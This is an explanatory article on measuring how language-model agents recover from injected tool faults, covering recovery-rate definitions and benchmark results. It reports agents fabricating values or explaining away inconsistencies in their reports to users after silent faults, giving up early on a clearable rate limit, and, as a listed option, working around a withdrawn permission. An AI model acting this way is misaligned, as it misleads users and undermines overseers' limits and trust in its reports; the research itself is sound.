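# How often language-model agents recover from injected faults

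## What is an injected fault, and what does a recovery rate measure?

Fault injection is a testing method in which an experimenter deliberately makes something go wrong in a system and observes what happens. Researchers now apply it to language-model agents, which are language models that work on a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a search function or a database query, or by acting in an environment, such as a web browser or a code repository. The injected fault may be a failed tool call, an altered value in a tool's output, a changed web page or a mistake planted in earlier work. To calculate a recovery rate, the experimenter counts how often the agent still reaches the goal and divides by some number of attempts. Researchers differ over which attempts to divide by and what counts as recovery, so the same runs can yield quite different percentages.

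### Where a fault can enter

*ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) describes the loop that tool-calling agents run. The surrounding software calls the model with the user's request and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns a tool's name and inputs. The software runs the tool, adds the output to the record as an observation and calls the model again, until the model replies without a tool call. A run is one attempt at one task, and its trajectory is the record of its steps. The scaffold is the prompts, checks, memory and retry logic around the model. The prompt grows with every pass, as OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes for a coding agent, so a wrong value from step three is usually still in the prompt at step thirty.

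Suppose a user asks an agent to move a flight from London to Lisbon from Tuesday to Wednesday, and to email the new arrival time to a colleague. The agent searches for Wednesday flights, rebooks, works out the arrival time and sends the email. An experimenter can interfere in four places:

- **Tool result.** The search returns a timeout, or a departure time that is two hours off.
- **Environment.** The chosen flight sells out between the search and the booking.
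- **History.** The agent takes over halfway, after an earlier step has already booked Thursday by mistake. A mistake that is present before the tested agent starts is an inherited error.
- **Reasoning text.** The experimenter edits the model's own working, so that a flight leaving at 9:40 and lasting two hours and fifty minutes lands at 13:30, an hour later than it should. This kind of test suits reasoning models, which developers have trained to write out extended reasoning before they answer or act.

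### Explicit and silent, transient and permanent

An explicit fault comes with an error message or a refused call. A silent fault returns a well-formed result that is wrong or incomplete, with no error message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, calls the two kinds loud and quiet, and other researchers write "implicit" for silent. To produce silent faults, Kraishan let the tool call succeed and then altered the result by changing a number by 20 to 60 percent, removing an item from a list, or replacing the value of a field. The type and shape of the result stayed the same, so the agent can catch such a fault only by comparing the content with something else it has read or knows.

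Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault can clear on retry, while a permanent fault lasts for the whole run, so the agent has to find another route or stop. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on an installation of GitLab, a platform for hosting code and tracking issues, using explicit error codes of both kinds. Code 429 means that the agent has sent too many requests and should wait before retrying, for either one second or five in these tests. Code 403 means that the agent lacks permission, so it should try another route or stop, because waiting does not help.

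Silent faults can also be temporary or persistent. A stale cache may return an old price once and the current price on the next request, while a corrupted database record returns the same wrong price every time. Retrying would fix the stale price, but an agent has no reason to retry unless it suspects the price is wrong.

Some faults fit these labels badly. A tool that hangs returns neither an error nor a result, and the run stalls unless the scaffold has a time limit. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, examines a harder case, where an agent updates a support ticket but the reply is lost. If the agent tries again, it may apply the update twice. If it assumes success, it may leave the ticket unchanged, and if it stops, the ticket's state remains unknown. Xu studied the scaffold rather than the model, by replaying 96 stored model responses while injecting ten classes of fault. One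 version of the scaffold used idempotency, which means that repeating an action has no further effect, to protect against duplicates, but it did not check the target system after a crash. In all 100 known cases where the crash came after the action had taken effect, on both Windows and Linux, that version produced no duplicate but could not establish what had happened. Avoiding further damage is therefore a weaker test than recovery, and a study has to specify which it counts.

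### Why experimenters cause the failures themselves

Fault injection comes from dependable computing, the branch of engineering that studies systems that must keep working when parts fail. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) explains why engineers use it. They struggle to identify the causes of failures in a system that is in use, because crashes destroy evidence and errors can take a long time to show visible effects. In a large system, they also struggle to recreate the circumstances of a failure. An experiment avoids both difficulties because the engineer chooses the fault and then monitors the system's response, including its built-in detection and recovery mechanisms.

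When an agent fails an ordinary task after forty steps, a researcher has to work out from the trajectory which step or steps caused the failure. With an injected fault, the experimenter knows what went wrong and when, and can give every model the same fault. The experimenter also controls the timing. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, sets out five points at which a tester can kill a worker process, ranging from before the work starts to after its completion is recorded. Kraishan observes that conventional programs have no awareness of a fault to study. An agent's written output, however, includes its interpretation of the situation, so a researcher can ask separately whether the agent noticed the problem and whether it went on to finish the task.

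Fault-injection tests do not measure how often faults occur in ordinary use. Gupta took the classes of error from GitLab's documentation but made up their timing, and weighted each class equally in the score. A 60 percent recovery rate on such a test does not mean that a deployed agent would recover from 60 percent of its faults. Estimating that would require knowing how often each fault occurs in deployment.

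### Clean runs and exposure

A recovery rate needs a baseline, usually a clean run, which is the same task with no fault injected. Agents fail many tasks even when no fault is injected, and without clean runs those failures would count as failed recoveries.

It also matters whether the planned fault occurred. If the experimenter attaches a fault to the currency converter and the agent does the conversion without using the converter, the run contains no fault. Exposure means that the fault occurred in the run because the agent took the step to which the experimenter had attached it. Some designs make exposure nearly certain. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) describes a test that killed the tool process at the first tool call of the second round. With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, this happened in 197 of 200 runs. In Kraishan's study, timeouts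 occurred in 99 percent of the runs planned for them, but the removal of a particular tool took effect in only 71 percent, because the agent had to call that tool first. Kraishan excluded the unexposed runs, which reduced the 1,536 planned fault runs to 1,310. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) injected faults with a fixed probability of 0.2, so exposure also depended partly on chance.

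In Iannillo's tests of GPT-4, a smaller GPT-4 variant and o3, 15 of 45 runs reached the correct answer when a tool was set to hang, compared with all 45 when the tool was only slow. In all 15 of those correct runs, the agent never called the blocked tool and answered from the model's own knowledge. None of the runs that called the tool succeeded, so the one-third success rate reflects avoidance rather than recovery. Avoiding an unreliable tool may well be a good trait in an agent, but a researcher who wants to know what happens after a fault has to look at the runs that were exposed to it.

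### Five measures

In a hypothetical experiment, an agent attempts each of 100 tasks twice, once clean and once with a fault planned. It solves 80 tasks in the clean runs. In the second set, the fault occurs in 90 runs, and 45 of those succeed. It never occurs in the other 10 runs, and 8 of those succeed. Of the 90 tasks where the fault occurred, the agent had solved 72 in the clean runs, and it solves 42 of those 72 despite the fault.

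N is the number of tasks, C is the number the agent solved clean, and F is the number it solved in the set with planned faults. E is the number of exposed runs, and S is the number of those that succeeded. E* and S* are the same two counts restricted to tasks that the agent solved clean.

| Measure | Formula | Worked case |
|---|---|---|
| Success under faults | F / N | (45 + 8) / 100 = 53% |
| Drop from clean success | C / N − F / N | 80% − 53% = 27 points |
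| Retained share | (F / N) ÷ (C / N) | 53 / 80 = 66% |
| Success given exposure | S / E | 45 / 90 = 50% |
| Success given exposure, on tasks solved clean | S* / E* | 42 / 72 = 58% |

All five results describe the same agent and the same 200 runs. An author could report that the agent "recovers" in 50, 53, 58 or 66 percent of cases without making an arithmetic error.

*Success under faults* is the simplest of these measures and the closest to what a user would experience if faults arrived in the same way. It combines the ability to do the task with the ability to deal with the fault, and it rises when the fault reaches fewer runs. If the fault had reached only 50 of the 100 runs, with the same success rates of 50 percent when exposed and 80 percent when not, success under faults would have been 65 percent, even though the agent would have handled faults no better.

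*Drop from clean success* and *retained share* both account for the baseline, but they can rank two agents in opposite orders. A weaker agent might solve 40 tasks clean and 24 in the set with planned faults. It would lose 16 points, against 27 for the agent in the worked case, so it would look sturdier by the first measure. But it would keep 60 percent of its clean success, against 66 percent, so it would look less sturdy by the second. Rabanser and colleagues use the retained share and cap it at 1, since an agent can by luck do slightly better with faults than without. Unexposed runs dilute both measures. If only 50 runs had been exposed, the retained share in the worked case would have been 81 percent.

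*Success given exposure* removes that dilution. It should be compared with clean success on the same 90 tasks, which is 72 of 90, or 80 percent, so the fault lowers this agent's success rate by 30 points on the tasks where it occurs. However, the sample is selected, because the agent's own choices determine which runs enter the denominator. Two agents that choose different tools will have met the fault on different tasks.

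*Success given exposure on tasks solved clean* measures recovery only on tasks the agent has already solved without faults. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, ran each version of a model once without faults on twenty tasks and injected faults only into the tasks it passed. This screen excludes tasks the agent cannot do, where failure gives no information about recovery. But it also selects easier tasks, and different ones for different agents. Under one of Hu's prompts, a version of Llama 3.1 stored at 8-bit precision passed 19 tasks and the 4-bit version passed 10, so their recovery rates were measured on different sets of tasks.

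Chance also affects the clean run. In the worked case, the agent failed 18 of the exposed tasks in the clean run but solved 3 of them with the fault present, because agents vary from run to run, not because the fault helped. Likewise, an agent that solves a task half the time can pass the clean run by luck and then fail half of its later runs even without a fault. The 58 percent therefore should not be compared with a baseline of 100 percent.

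Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it left the environment in the same final state as a clean run by the same model on the same task. Across six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, two clean runs agreed with each other only 63.3 percent of the time. Agreement ranged from 84.4 percent for the non-reasoning version of Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41.7 percent for three of the other models. A recovery rate of 60 percent under this test would therefore mean the fault did little harm. Using a single clean run per task is cheaper than repeating the clean runs, but it doesn't separate the effect of the fault from ordinary variation between runs.

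### When stopping is the right response

The worked case counts every run that misses the goal as a failure, which is too harsh when the fault leaves the agent no way to reach it. If the only tool that can issue a refund is down for the whole run, or an administrator has withdrawn the agent's permission to write files, the agent can invent a result, repeat the call until its budget runs out, look for a way around the restriction, or stop and report what is blocked. Reporting the block serves the user best, but a score based only on task completion gives all four responses zero.

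Gupta included such a condition, in which the agent lost a permission partway through, and wrote that stopping and reporting may then be appropriate even though the task fails. The main score still included this condition, which made up 36 of the 216 planned runs for each model and type of feedback, so no agent could have scored above 83 percent.

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead compute the recovery rate over exposed runs and count an agent as recovering if it clears a transient fault by retrying, switches to another valid route, or abandons a task that the fault has made unsolvable. They could tell when a task had become unsolvable because they built each task from a graph of tool calls and listed every valid route in advance. Experimenters seldom have such a list for a live website or a large code repository, and counting every stop as a recovery there would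 reward agents that give up early.

Agents sometimes give up early. In 20 of Gupta's runs, GPT-4o mini met a rate limit that would have cleared after one or five seconds. The agent had received a message that listed its unfinished steps and told it to report the task as incomplete if a required step remained blocked. It still had six tools available, but it called none of them and reported that rate limiting had prevented completion. The agent finished the task in all 20 matching runs without that instruction. In 15 of those runs it received a message that only offered another turn, and in the other five it received no such message.

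## How often do agents recover when a tool call fails?

Agents recover from most tool failures that come with an error message and clear on a retry. They recover much less often from lasting failures, unless there is an easy substitute for the broken tool. The most detailed evidence comes from ToolMaze, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues. When the prompt warned that tools might fail, nine models recovered from an average of 81.4 percent of transient faults with error messages, but only 38.1 percent of permanent ones.

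### How ToolMaze places a fault and scores the response

Zhu and colleagues wrote 270 simulated tools, modelled on real services for jobs such as booking flights, converting currency and controlling household devices. Each tool looks up its output in a fixed table, so real outages can't affect the test. To make a task, a language model chains several tools together so that the output of one feeds a later one. The researchers list the valid routes, and another language model then rewrites the chain as an ordinary request, such as a question about Apple's share price from someone whose account is in euros. An independent model tries to reconstruct the chain from the request alone, and the researchers keep the task only if the two chains match.

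This process produced 400 base tasks, with 100 at each of four levels of complexity:

- Linear tasks have a single route, and no tool has a substitute.
- Tasks with one simple alternative offer a second way to do one step, such as another weather service or a short sequence of tools that does the same job.
- Multi-route tasks also offer a second way to do a step, but both ways are sequences of several tools, so the agent has to exchange one whole sequence for another.
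- Multi-branch tasks combine several such choices and need 11 tool calls on average, compared with between five and seven at the other levels.

Each task has five versions, one clean and four with different kinds of fault, which makes 2,000 test cases. Zhu and colleagues choose in advance where the fault occurs. If a step can use any of several tools, the fault occurs at the first one the agent calls and the others keep working, so an agent cannot avoid it by luck. Every model receives the same faulty response. A transient explicit fault might be the message "Service Temporarily Unavailable", which disappears after the first call. A permanent one might report that the tool no longer exists or that the account is suspended. Silent faults are correctly formatted responses that make no sense, such as a negative price, or Tokyo's weather in reply to a question about Beijing. The researchers intended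 them to be detectable by common sense. The agent has 25 steps to finish the task.

An agent counts as recovering if it makes a valid retry, switch or stop, even if it later fails another part of the task, so its recovery rate can be higher than its clean success rate. For example, under a standard prompt with no warning about failures, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B recovered from 75.1 percent of transient explicit faults but completed only 40.5 percent of those tasks. It completed 41.5 percent in clean runs, so these faults lowered its completion rate by only one percentage point.

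### When a retry is enough

When the prompt warned about failures, recovery from transient explicit faults ranged from 57.7 percent for MiniMax-M2.7 to 90.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The nine models completed about 60 percent of the tasks in clean runs, which had no injected faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 76.3 percent of tasks in clean runs and 75.5 percent with a transient error, retaining 99 percent of its clean success. MiniMax-M2.7 fell from 55.5 to 44.3 percent, retaining 80 percent. When the prompt did not mention failures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 49 percent of the tasks with a transient error.

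In a typical failure, the date-conversion tool in a linear task returned an error on its first call. One model called it again and carried on, while another never retried it and left the rest of the task incomplete.

*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) measures how often agents retry a failed action. Its tasks require agents to work out which action does what, and 15 percent of actions fail at random. After a timeout, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the action immediately in 71.8 percent of cases and eventually in 78.7 percent. The eventual retry rate was 58.6 percent for GPT-5.4 and 59.4 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model, never retried immediately and tended to abandon correct ideas about what the action did. These figures count attempts rather than successes, so they cannot be compared with the ToolMaze rates. They do suggest that some agents miss an easy recovery because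 they take a temporary error as evidence that they chose the wrong action. In a harder version, where the effects of actions also changed during the run, GPT-5.4's eventual retry rate fell to 43.6 percent. Timeouts were more ambiguous in that version, since the action might really have stopped working.

A higher recovery rate does not always mean that more tasks succeed. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) contains 6,800 simulated tasks that involve editing records, retrieving information, handling files and scheduling. It injects five types of fault: timeouts, rate limits, refused authorization, changes to a tool's expected inputs, and rewritten error messages that mislead the agent. Each task limits the number of steps, tool calls and retries.

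Sigdel and Baral tested three scripted policies, not language models, on 1,000 of these tasks. After timeouts, the simplest script had a recovery rate of zero, while a version that repaired common errors in its inputs had a rate of 50.2 percent. Their task success rates in the timeout condition were nearly the same, at 49.9 and 50.2 percent. All three scripts completed 25 percent of tasks overall and none of the tasks with rate limits or refused authorization. Raising the cap on tool calls from 4 to 32 made no difference. The zeros don't show how a language model would perform, but the timeout result shows that recovery rates can mislead when a study doesn't also report task success.

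### When the agent needs another tool

The 38.1 percent average for permanent explicit faults combines very different results from the four levels of complexity. The table gives mean recovery rates with the warning prompt, calculated from Zhu and colleagues' rates for each model. It leaves out two of the nine models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were far better at stopping when no route remained.

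| Kind of fault | Linear | One simple alternative | Multi-route | Multi-branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, transient | 87% | 79% | 87% | 66% |
| Explicit, permanent | 29% | 61% | 27% | 24% |
| Silent, transient | 6% | 35% | 15% | 18% |
| Silent, permanent | 12% | 31% | 6% | 13% |

Averaged over all kinds of fault, tasks with one simple alternative were easier to recover in than linear tasks or more complex ones. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to task structure. In a linear task, one broken tool blocks the whole chain. Adding a substitute for that tool lets the agent continue with little planning. In a multi-route task, the agent has to abandon a whole sequence and follow a different one from its start. A multi-branch task is longer still and can contain a separate fault in each branch, so an agent may recover from one fault and fail at the next.

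In the table, having a simple alternative brought no advantage for transient explicit faults, where linear tasks had the higher rate. A substitute helps little if calling the same tool again would have worked. The advantage for explicit faults therefore comes from permanent ones, and part of it arises because the two kinds of task require different responses. The only correct response to a permanent fault in a linear task is to stop, so the 29 percent is a rate of stopping, while the 61 percent is mostly a rate of switching to a substitute.

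Agents recovered less often when the faults were silent. Across all nine models, the average recovery rate was 53.75 percentage points lower for silent transient faults than for explicit ones, and 20.54 points lower for silent permanent faults. Subtracting those gaps from the explicit rates gives recovery of about 28 percent for silent transient faults and 18 percent for silent permanent ones. The gap for permanent faults is smaller mainly because recovery from explicit permanent faults was already low.

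### When any call can fail

Most tasks in ToolMaze contain a single planned fault. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead adds frequent random faults to existing benchmarks that simulate customer service in shops, airlines and telecoms or test sequences of function calls. Each call to a tool that is not deliberately blocked has a 60 percent chance of a clean response. Otherwise, the agent gets one of nine kinds of failure. Six are explicit, such as a timeout or a server error, and prevent the action from running. The other three let the action run but return partial, stale or false data. If the draws are independent, an agent that makes five calls has a 92 percent chance of at least one fault. Random faults are capped at five per run and two in a row on the same tool, so an agent that keeps retrying an unblocked tool will eventually get a clean response.

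They also decide in advance which response can rescue the task. In the first scenario, the original route stays open and a retry can work. In the second, they block one route for the whole run, so the agent has to switch to an equivalent tool. In the third, they block every route, and the agent should stop and hand the problem to someone else. If the faults were purely random, an agent could blindly repeat every call and look competent because the errors happened to clear, or make a sensible switch and look incompetent because the second tool happened to fail as well.

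Chen and colleagues tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, using the tools that came with each benchmark. Success fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by between 1.8 and 46.7 percentage points. The exception was Qwen3-8B on 50 airline tasks, where success rose from 32 to 38 percent. Chen and colleagues attribute this rise and several of the smaller losses to noise.

Both ends of the range come from the same model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. On 473 retail tasks, its success rate fell from 71.9 percent in clean runs to 25.2 percent with faults, a retained share of 35 percent (25.2 ÷ 71.9). On 114 telecom tasks, it fell only from 21.1 to 19.3 percent, a retained share of 91 percent. The higher share does not necessarily mean the model handled faults better in telecom, because its success rate in clean runs was already so low that it had little room to fall.

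Results from Chen and colleagues support the ToolMaze finding about simple alternatives. They ran Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 402 retail tasks, and it completed 64.3 percent without faults but 20.1 percent with faults and the original tools. When they added five tools that offered other ways to reach the same data, success under faults rose to 31.9 percent, even though they now blocked some routes on purpose. Qwen3-8B improved from 33.3 to 39.4 percent under faults, compared with 58.3 percent without them.

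The 60 percent setting is a deliberately harsh test, not an estimate of how often tools fail. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tried to base their mix of faults on real incidents. They collected 57,240 discussions from the public repositories of tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, and used a language model to classify the failures that users and developers described. In the resulting mix, 91.3 percent of faults were permanent, 0.75 percent were transient, and the rest were intermittent. Explicit errors made up 71.2 percent. Bug reports exaggerate the share of permanent faults because people seldom report an error that disappears on its own. Still, if the true mix is similar, a high rate of recovery by retry is less valuable than it looks.

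Iannillo and colleagues ran two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, on 25 tasks with three kinds of scaffold. They compared 450 runs set up to inject faults with 450 matching runs without faults. The mean task-completion score, assigned by a judge model, was 8.08 out of 10 without faults and 3.23 with them, a loss of 60 percent. The loss rises to 67 percent if the 55 runs in which no fault actually occurred are excluded. Yet 91.1 percent of the larger model's runs and 95.6 percent of the smaller model's still finished without a crash or a timeout, so an operator who monitored only whether runs finished would have noticed very little of this decline.

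### When the agent should stop

Linear tasks with a permanent explicit fault are the clearest test of whether agents stop when they should, because the agent has no other way to complete the task. The seven models in the table stopped correctly in 21 to 45 percent of exposed runs with the warning prompt, which included an instruction to halt and report a step that no tool could accomplish. The range was 8 to 14 percent with the standard prompt, which included an instruction to complete every part of the request. Agents that didn't stop correctly usually continued with the task. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, an agent received a permanent error and kept calling the tools that depended on the missing result.

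GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much better at this with the warning, and each stopped correctly in at least 80 percent of exposed runs. But GPT-5.5 scored 85.7 percent in the linear tasks and only 5.2 percent in the multi-route tasks, where a second route was still open. It was able to do multi-route tasks, since it completed 64 percent of them when the error was transient. A plausible explanation is that it stopped whenever a tool failed permanently, without looking for the other route. A high rate of correct stopping therefore doesn't show that an agent can judge when to stop, unless the agent also does well on tasks it could still have finished.

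Chen and colleagues used their unsolvable scenario in training but did not score it, because the underlying benchmarks give no credit for a task that ends incomplete. Their published losses therefore cover only tasks that the agent could still complete. They also chose not to reward the model directly for stopping, since that might have taught it to give up too early.

Researchers also disagree about how an agent should stop. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for judging when agents should decline to act, an agent should respond to the persistent failure of a necessary tool by reporting the failure and saying that it cannot complete the task or give a reliable result. It may also continue if it clearly labels the parts of its answer that cannot be verified because of the failure. An agent fails the test if it improvises with other tools and presents the result as complete, or if it invents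 the missing information. This is more lenient than the ToolMaze rule, under which an agent that continues to a dependent tool has failed to recover.

### When the action may already have happened

In the cases so far, a retry wasted at most a few steps. Retrying is riskier when a timeout leaves the agent unsure whether a change went through, as with the support ticket whose reply was lost. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested the decision whether to retry on four software tasks, such as opening an issue or publishing a release. The call times out, and a lookup finds no trace of the result. The original request may have failed, may still be running, or may have finished without yet appearing in the lookup. A plain retry is harmless if the request failed but creates a duplicate in the other two cases.

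Many services use an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues told the models that reusing the original key was safe, and varied how the prompt described a second, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, two OpenAI models, made the safe retry in all 40 decisions under every wording. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 40 of 40 decisions when the prompt mentioned only the valid key, and in 39 of 40 when the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string". When it was labelled "Candidate recovery key", Luna made the safe retry in only 10 of 40 decisions, retried with the invalid key in 11, and left the matter unresolved in 19.

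Those 11 retries show why Liu and colleagues score the decision separately from the outcome. Each would have succeeded if the original request had failed, so a test of only the final state could have counted some of them as recoveries. The experiment is narrow, however, because each run consisted of one decision and the models had extended reasoning switched off.

GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score does not seem to hold in longer runs. Liu and colleagues quote results from Limbo, a benchmark in which agents act over several turns and the original action sometimes takes effect late. In those late cases, the duplication rate was 65 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25 percent for the newer GPT-6 Astra. None of the 432 repeated requests that kept the original key produced a duplicate, so the problem is agents omitting or changing the key.

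A scaffold can make this decision instead of the model. Xu replayed stored model responses through a full scaffold and three simpler versions. The full version records each action before sending it, attaches a stable key and checks the target system after a crash. In 200 cases of a crash or a repeated delivery, it never repeated an action, while each of the simpler versions did so in 117. In a further test, where the reply was lost or delayed, the simpler versions repeated the action in 66 of 100 cases. All the failures in that test came from adding alerts and updating tickets. The simpler versions never moved a case from one state to another twice, because the target system checked the current state first and rejected the second request.

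The full version also resolved all 100 crashes whose outcome the version without a target check could not establish, but this protection slowed it to about a seventh of the simplest version's speed. When Xu made its evidence storage fail, the full version left 75 of 100 actions unresolved rather than mark them complete without proof.

### When the fault is in the model

A tool call can also fail because the model produces a bad call. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, simulated a memory error by flipping two bits in one randomly chosen model weight. The damage lasted for the whole run, while the tools and the environment worked normally. Such an agent has to notice and repair its own mistake using the same damaged model that made it.

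The recovery measurements come from AgentDojo, an existing benchmark of tool-calling tasks designed to test security. The damage led to two kinds of visible error: malformed tool calls and "token storms", in which the model repeats a single token until it reaches its output limit. The recovery rate for each kind is the share of damaged runs with that error in which the agent still completed the user's task.

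| Model | Recovery after a malformed call | Recovery after a token storm |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9% | 0% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 3.3% | 0% |

Some agents repaired malformed calls by noticing that the change they wanted had not happened and sending a corrected call. Others compared the failed call with the tool's description and found the mismatch. The same skills help with ordinary tool errors, but the recovery rates here are far below the 81.4 percent for transient explicit faults in ToolMaze. The figures are not directly comparable, because Rubey and colleagues require the agent to finish the whole task and ToolMaze does not. In a separate replay across AgentDojo, the undamaged Qwen3.6-27B completed 56 percent of the tasks, so even a model that always repaired its calls would probably have scored well below 100 percent.

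The zeros for token storms come partly from the test software. AgentDojo treats a turn without a valid action as a lack of progress and ends the run, so the agent never gets a second attempt. A scaffold that cut off the runaway output and called the model again might produce some recoveries, although the damaged weight would remain. Most of the flipped bits did much less harm. On HomeBench, a set of smart-home instructions that the model answers in a single turn, they lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 75.6 to 71.4 percent.

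## Why are faults without an error message harder to recover from?

To recover from a silent fault, an agent first has to notice it, and the only clue is the content of the result. In ToolMaze, recovery rates were around 37 percentage points lower when the faults were silent, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to agents trusting corrupted outputs too much. Studies that measure noticing and recovery separately support that explanation, but they also show that an agent can fail after noticing a silent fault, or leave everything in the right state without noticing it.

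### The broken calculator

The finding goes back to *Tools Fail*, in which Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five language models a calculator that returned wrong answers. They generated 300 equations with two operations and three whole numbers, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and altered each correct result by replacing a digit, adding or removing digits, or flipping the sign. For (2 + 3) × 5, the calculator might return 21, 205 or −25. The prompt showed the model this output and asked for the answer, letting it write out some reasoning first.

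| Model | Best accuracy without a calculator | With a correct calculator | With a broken calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 98.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 97.7% | 76.0% |
| Command-R | 63.3% | 86.3% | 16.0% |
| Command-R+ | 77.3% | 93.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90.3% | 98.3% | 83.7% |

Every model did worse with the broken calculator than it could do alone. Sun and colleagues found that the models tended to copy the wrong output and make up a justification for it. The scores without a calculator come from prompts that asked for step-by-step working, which may explain part of the gap. When the prompt asked only for the answer, GPT-4 scored 64.0 percent without a calculator, lower than its score with the broken one. The other four models still did better alone.

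In a second test, the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's output. Sun and colleagues mixed the 300 wrong results with 300 correct ones, so a model that accepted everything would score 50 percent. GPT-3.5 scored 79 percent and GPT-4 scored 92 percent. GPT-3.5 therefore often detected wrong outputs when that was its only task, but it usually repeated them when it had to solve the equation. A warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the equations from 23 to 53 percent, but it did not help Command-R.

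The models rejected wrong results more often when more of the characters had changed, and much less often when the correct answer was above a million. They also detected errors more often in equations they could solve themselves. But the larger models rejected most of the wrong results even for equations they could not solve, so a model can sometimes detect a wrong answer without being able to produce the right one.

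Sun and colleagues divide handling a tool failure into noticing it, working out its cause, and choosing a response. An explicit error can make all three steps easy. If an agent doesn't notice a silent fault, it never reaches the other two steps.

### How often agents notice

A calculator puzzle has one output and no plan to track. Kraishan tested whether models noticed faults in longer tasks, using 24 from an existing function-calling benchmark. Each task consists of several user requests (median five) in simulated environments such as a file system, a travel-booking service or a car's controls. Six models made 1,920 runs, of which 384 had no injected fault. Each of the others had one: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed input or a false value in an otherwise normal result.

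A judge model decided whether an agent had noticed a fault by reading one tool call, its result and the agent's next message. The judge was not told whether the run contained a fault. Kraishan also labelled a sample of 92 runs by hand and agreed with the judge on 85.9 percent of them.

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of 936 runs with an explicit fault and 58.8 percent of 374 runs with a silent one. They also did so in 26.8 percent of 306 clean runs in which the tool call had succeeded. Some of those complaints may have been reasonable, because the environments produce errors of their own, such as failed logins. But the 58.8 percent probably includes some complaints unrelated to the false value. If agents would have complained in 26.8 percent of the silent-fault runs anyway, the false value prompted a complaint in about 44 percent of the remaining runs (32.0 ÷ 73.2).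 The same correction gives 88 percent for explicit faults.

The three explicit faults call for different responses, yet agents noticed them at almost the same rate, between 91.2 and 91.6 percent. Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the error message than to the content of the result. A false value leaves clues, such as a fuel level larger than the tank or a list that has lost an item since the agent last read it. In some runs where agents missed the fault, they explained away the inconsistency in their report to the user.

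The runs reuse the same 24 tasks, so these rates are less precise than they would be with the same number of independent runs. The 95 percent interval for silent faults is 45.7 to 71.2 percent. The judge saw only the agent's written output, so if an agent spotted the false value but didn't write about it, the judge counted it as not noticing.

### A wrong report from a correct environment

Agents missed 41 percent of the silent faults, but those faults barely changed the final state of the environment. The final state matched that of a clean run in 60.4 percent of silent-fault runs, compared with 63.3 percent when two clean runs were compared with each other. The match rate was similar for timeouts (59.6 percent) and renamed inputs (59.2 percent). Only a missing tool clearly lowered it, to 39.9 percent.

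Kraishan changed the value the agent received but left the environment alone, so a false value damages the environment only when the agent uses it to decide on an action. Suppose a user asks an agent to lock a car's doors and say how much fuel is left. The tank holds 10 gallons, but the tool returns 13. The agent locks the doors and reports 13 gallons. The user has a wrong answer, but the run counts as recovered because the doors are locked and the tank still holds 10 gallons, as in a clean run. If the user had asked the agent to fill the tank to 20 gallons, the agent would have added 7 gallons instead of 10, and the final state would have been wrong too.

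Other tests of task completion can also miss the damage. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes faults copied from real production incidents. Corrupted values spread to later steps in roughly one in five of the runs where the researchers could trace them, and about two thirds of those runs still passed.

Kraishan's results also make it hard to tell how much noticing helps. Agents recovered in 55.6 percent of runs in which they noticed a problem and 55.7 percent of runs in which they did not. But this comparison mixes very different faults. Agents usually noticed a missing tool but often could not work around it, while they often missed a false value that left the environment unharmed. Among runs with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed. The ratio fell to 1.29 after Kraishan also accounted for differences between models, an effect small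 enough to be due to chance.

### Truncated data and denied permission

Grading the agent's answer can catch errors that a comparison of final states misses. For *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) built RetryRealistic, a test environment made from real files, small databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Each of its 30 tasks needs a minimum of two to seven tool calls and has another route around the fault. The nine types of fault include timeouts, denied permission and truncated data. Four agents each completed 525 runs with a planned fault, 2,100 in total. In 118 of those runs, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault, but Kaynar and colleagues kept them in the results.

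A judge model compared each final answer with the known correct one. It labelled an answer "fabricated" if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact. If the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result, the judge counted that as an honest failure.

| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
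| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |

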